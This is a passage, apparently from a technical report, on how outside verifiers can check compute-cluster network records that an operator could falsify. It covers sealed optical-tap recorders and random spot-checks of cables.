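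An outside verifier, such as a regulator or a foreign government checking compliance with an agreement, can't assume the operator's records are accurate. The operator owns both ends of every cable, as well as the collector and the database, so it could supply a complete set of consistent but false records. Sarbakysh and Moskvin call their own software-only monitor "trivially spoofable" because it runs on the equipment of the company under inspection.

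*Verifiable Network-Performance Measurements* (Argyraki, Maniatis and Singla, 2010) addresses a related problem on the internet. It proposes that each network report its own packet loss and delay in a way that prevents it from greatly exaggerating its performance. Internet traffic passes between networks with different owners, who can compare their measurements. A cluster has only one owner, so the verifier must supply a second source of measurements.

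An independent source of measurements has to be hardware the operator can't secretly change, such as an optical tap connected to a sealed recorder with its own signing key. Sarbakysh and Moskvin report that two groups, Ulyssean and Amodo, have built prototypes with physical taps. A data processing unit that the operator bought and manages would not be independent, even though it can protect the operator from an intruder on the server.

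The verifier may not need to measure every cable all the time. Suppose the operator hands over its counter readings before learning which cables the verifier measured. If the readings for 5 percent of the cables are false, a random check of 60 cables has a 95 percent chance of including at least one of those cables. This works only if the operator has declared every cable, so inspectors would also have to compare the installed cabling with the operator's list.
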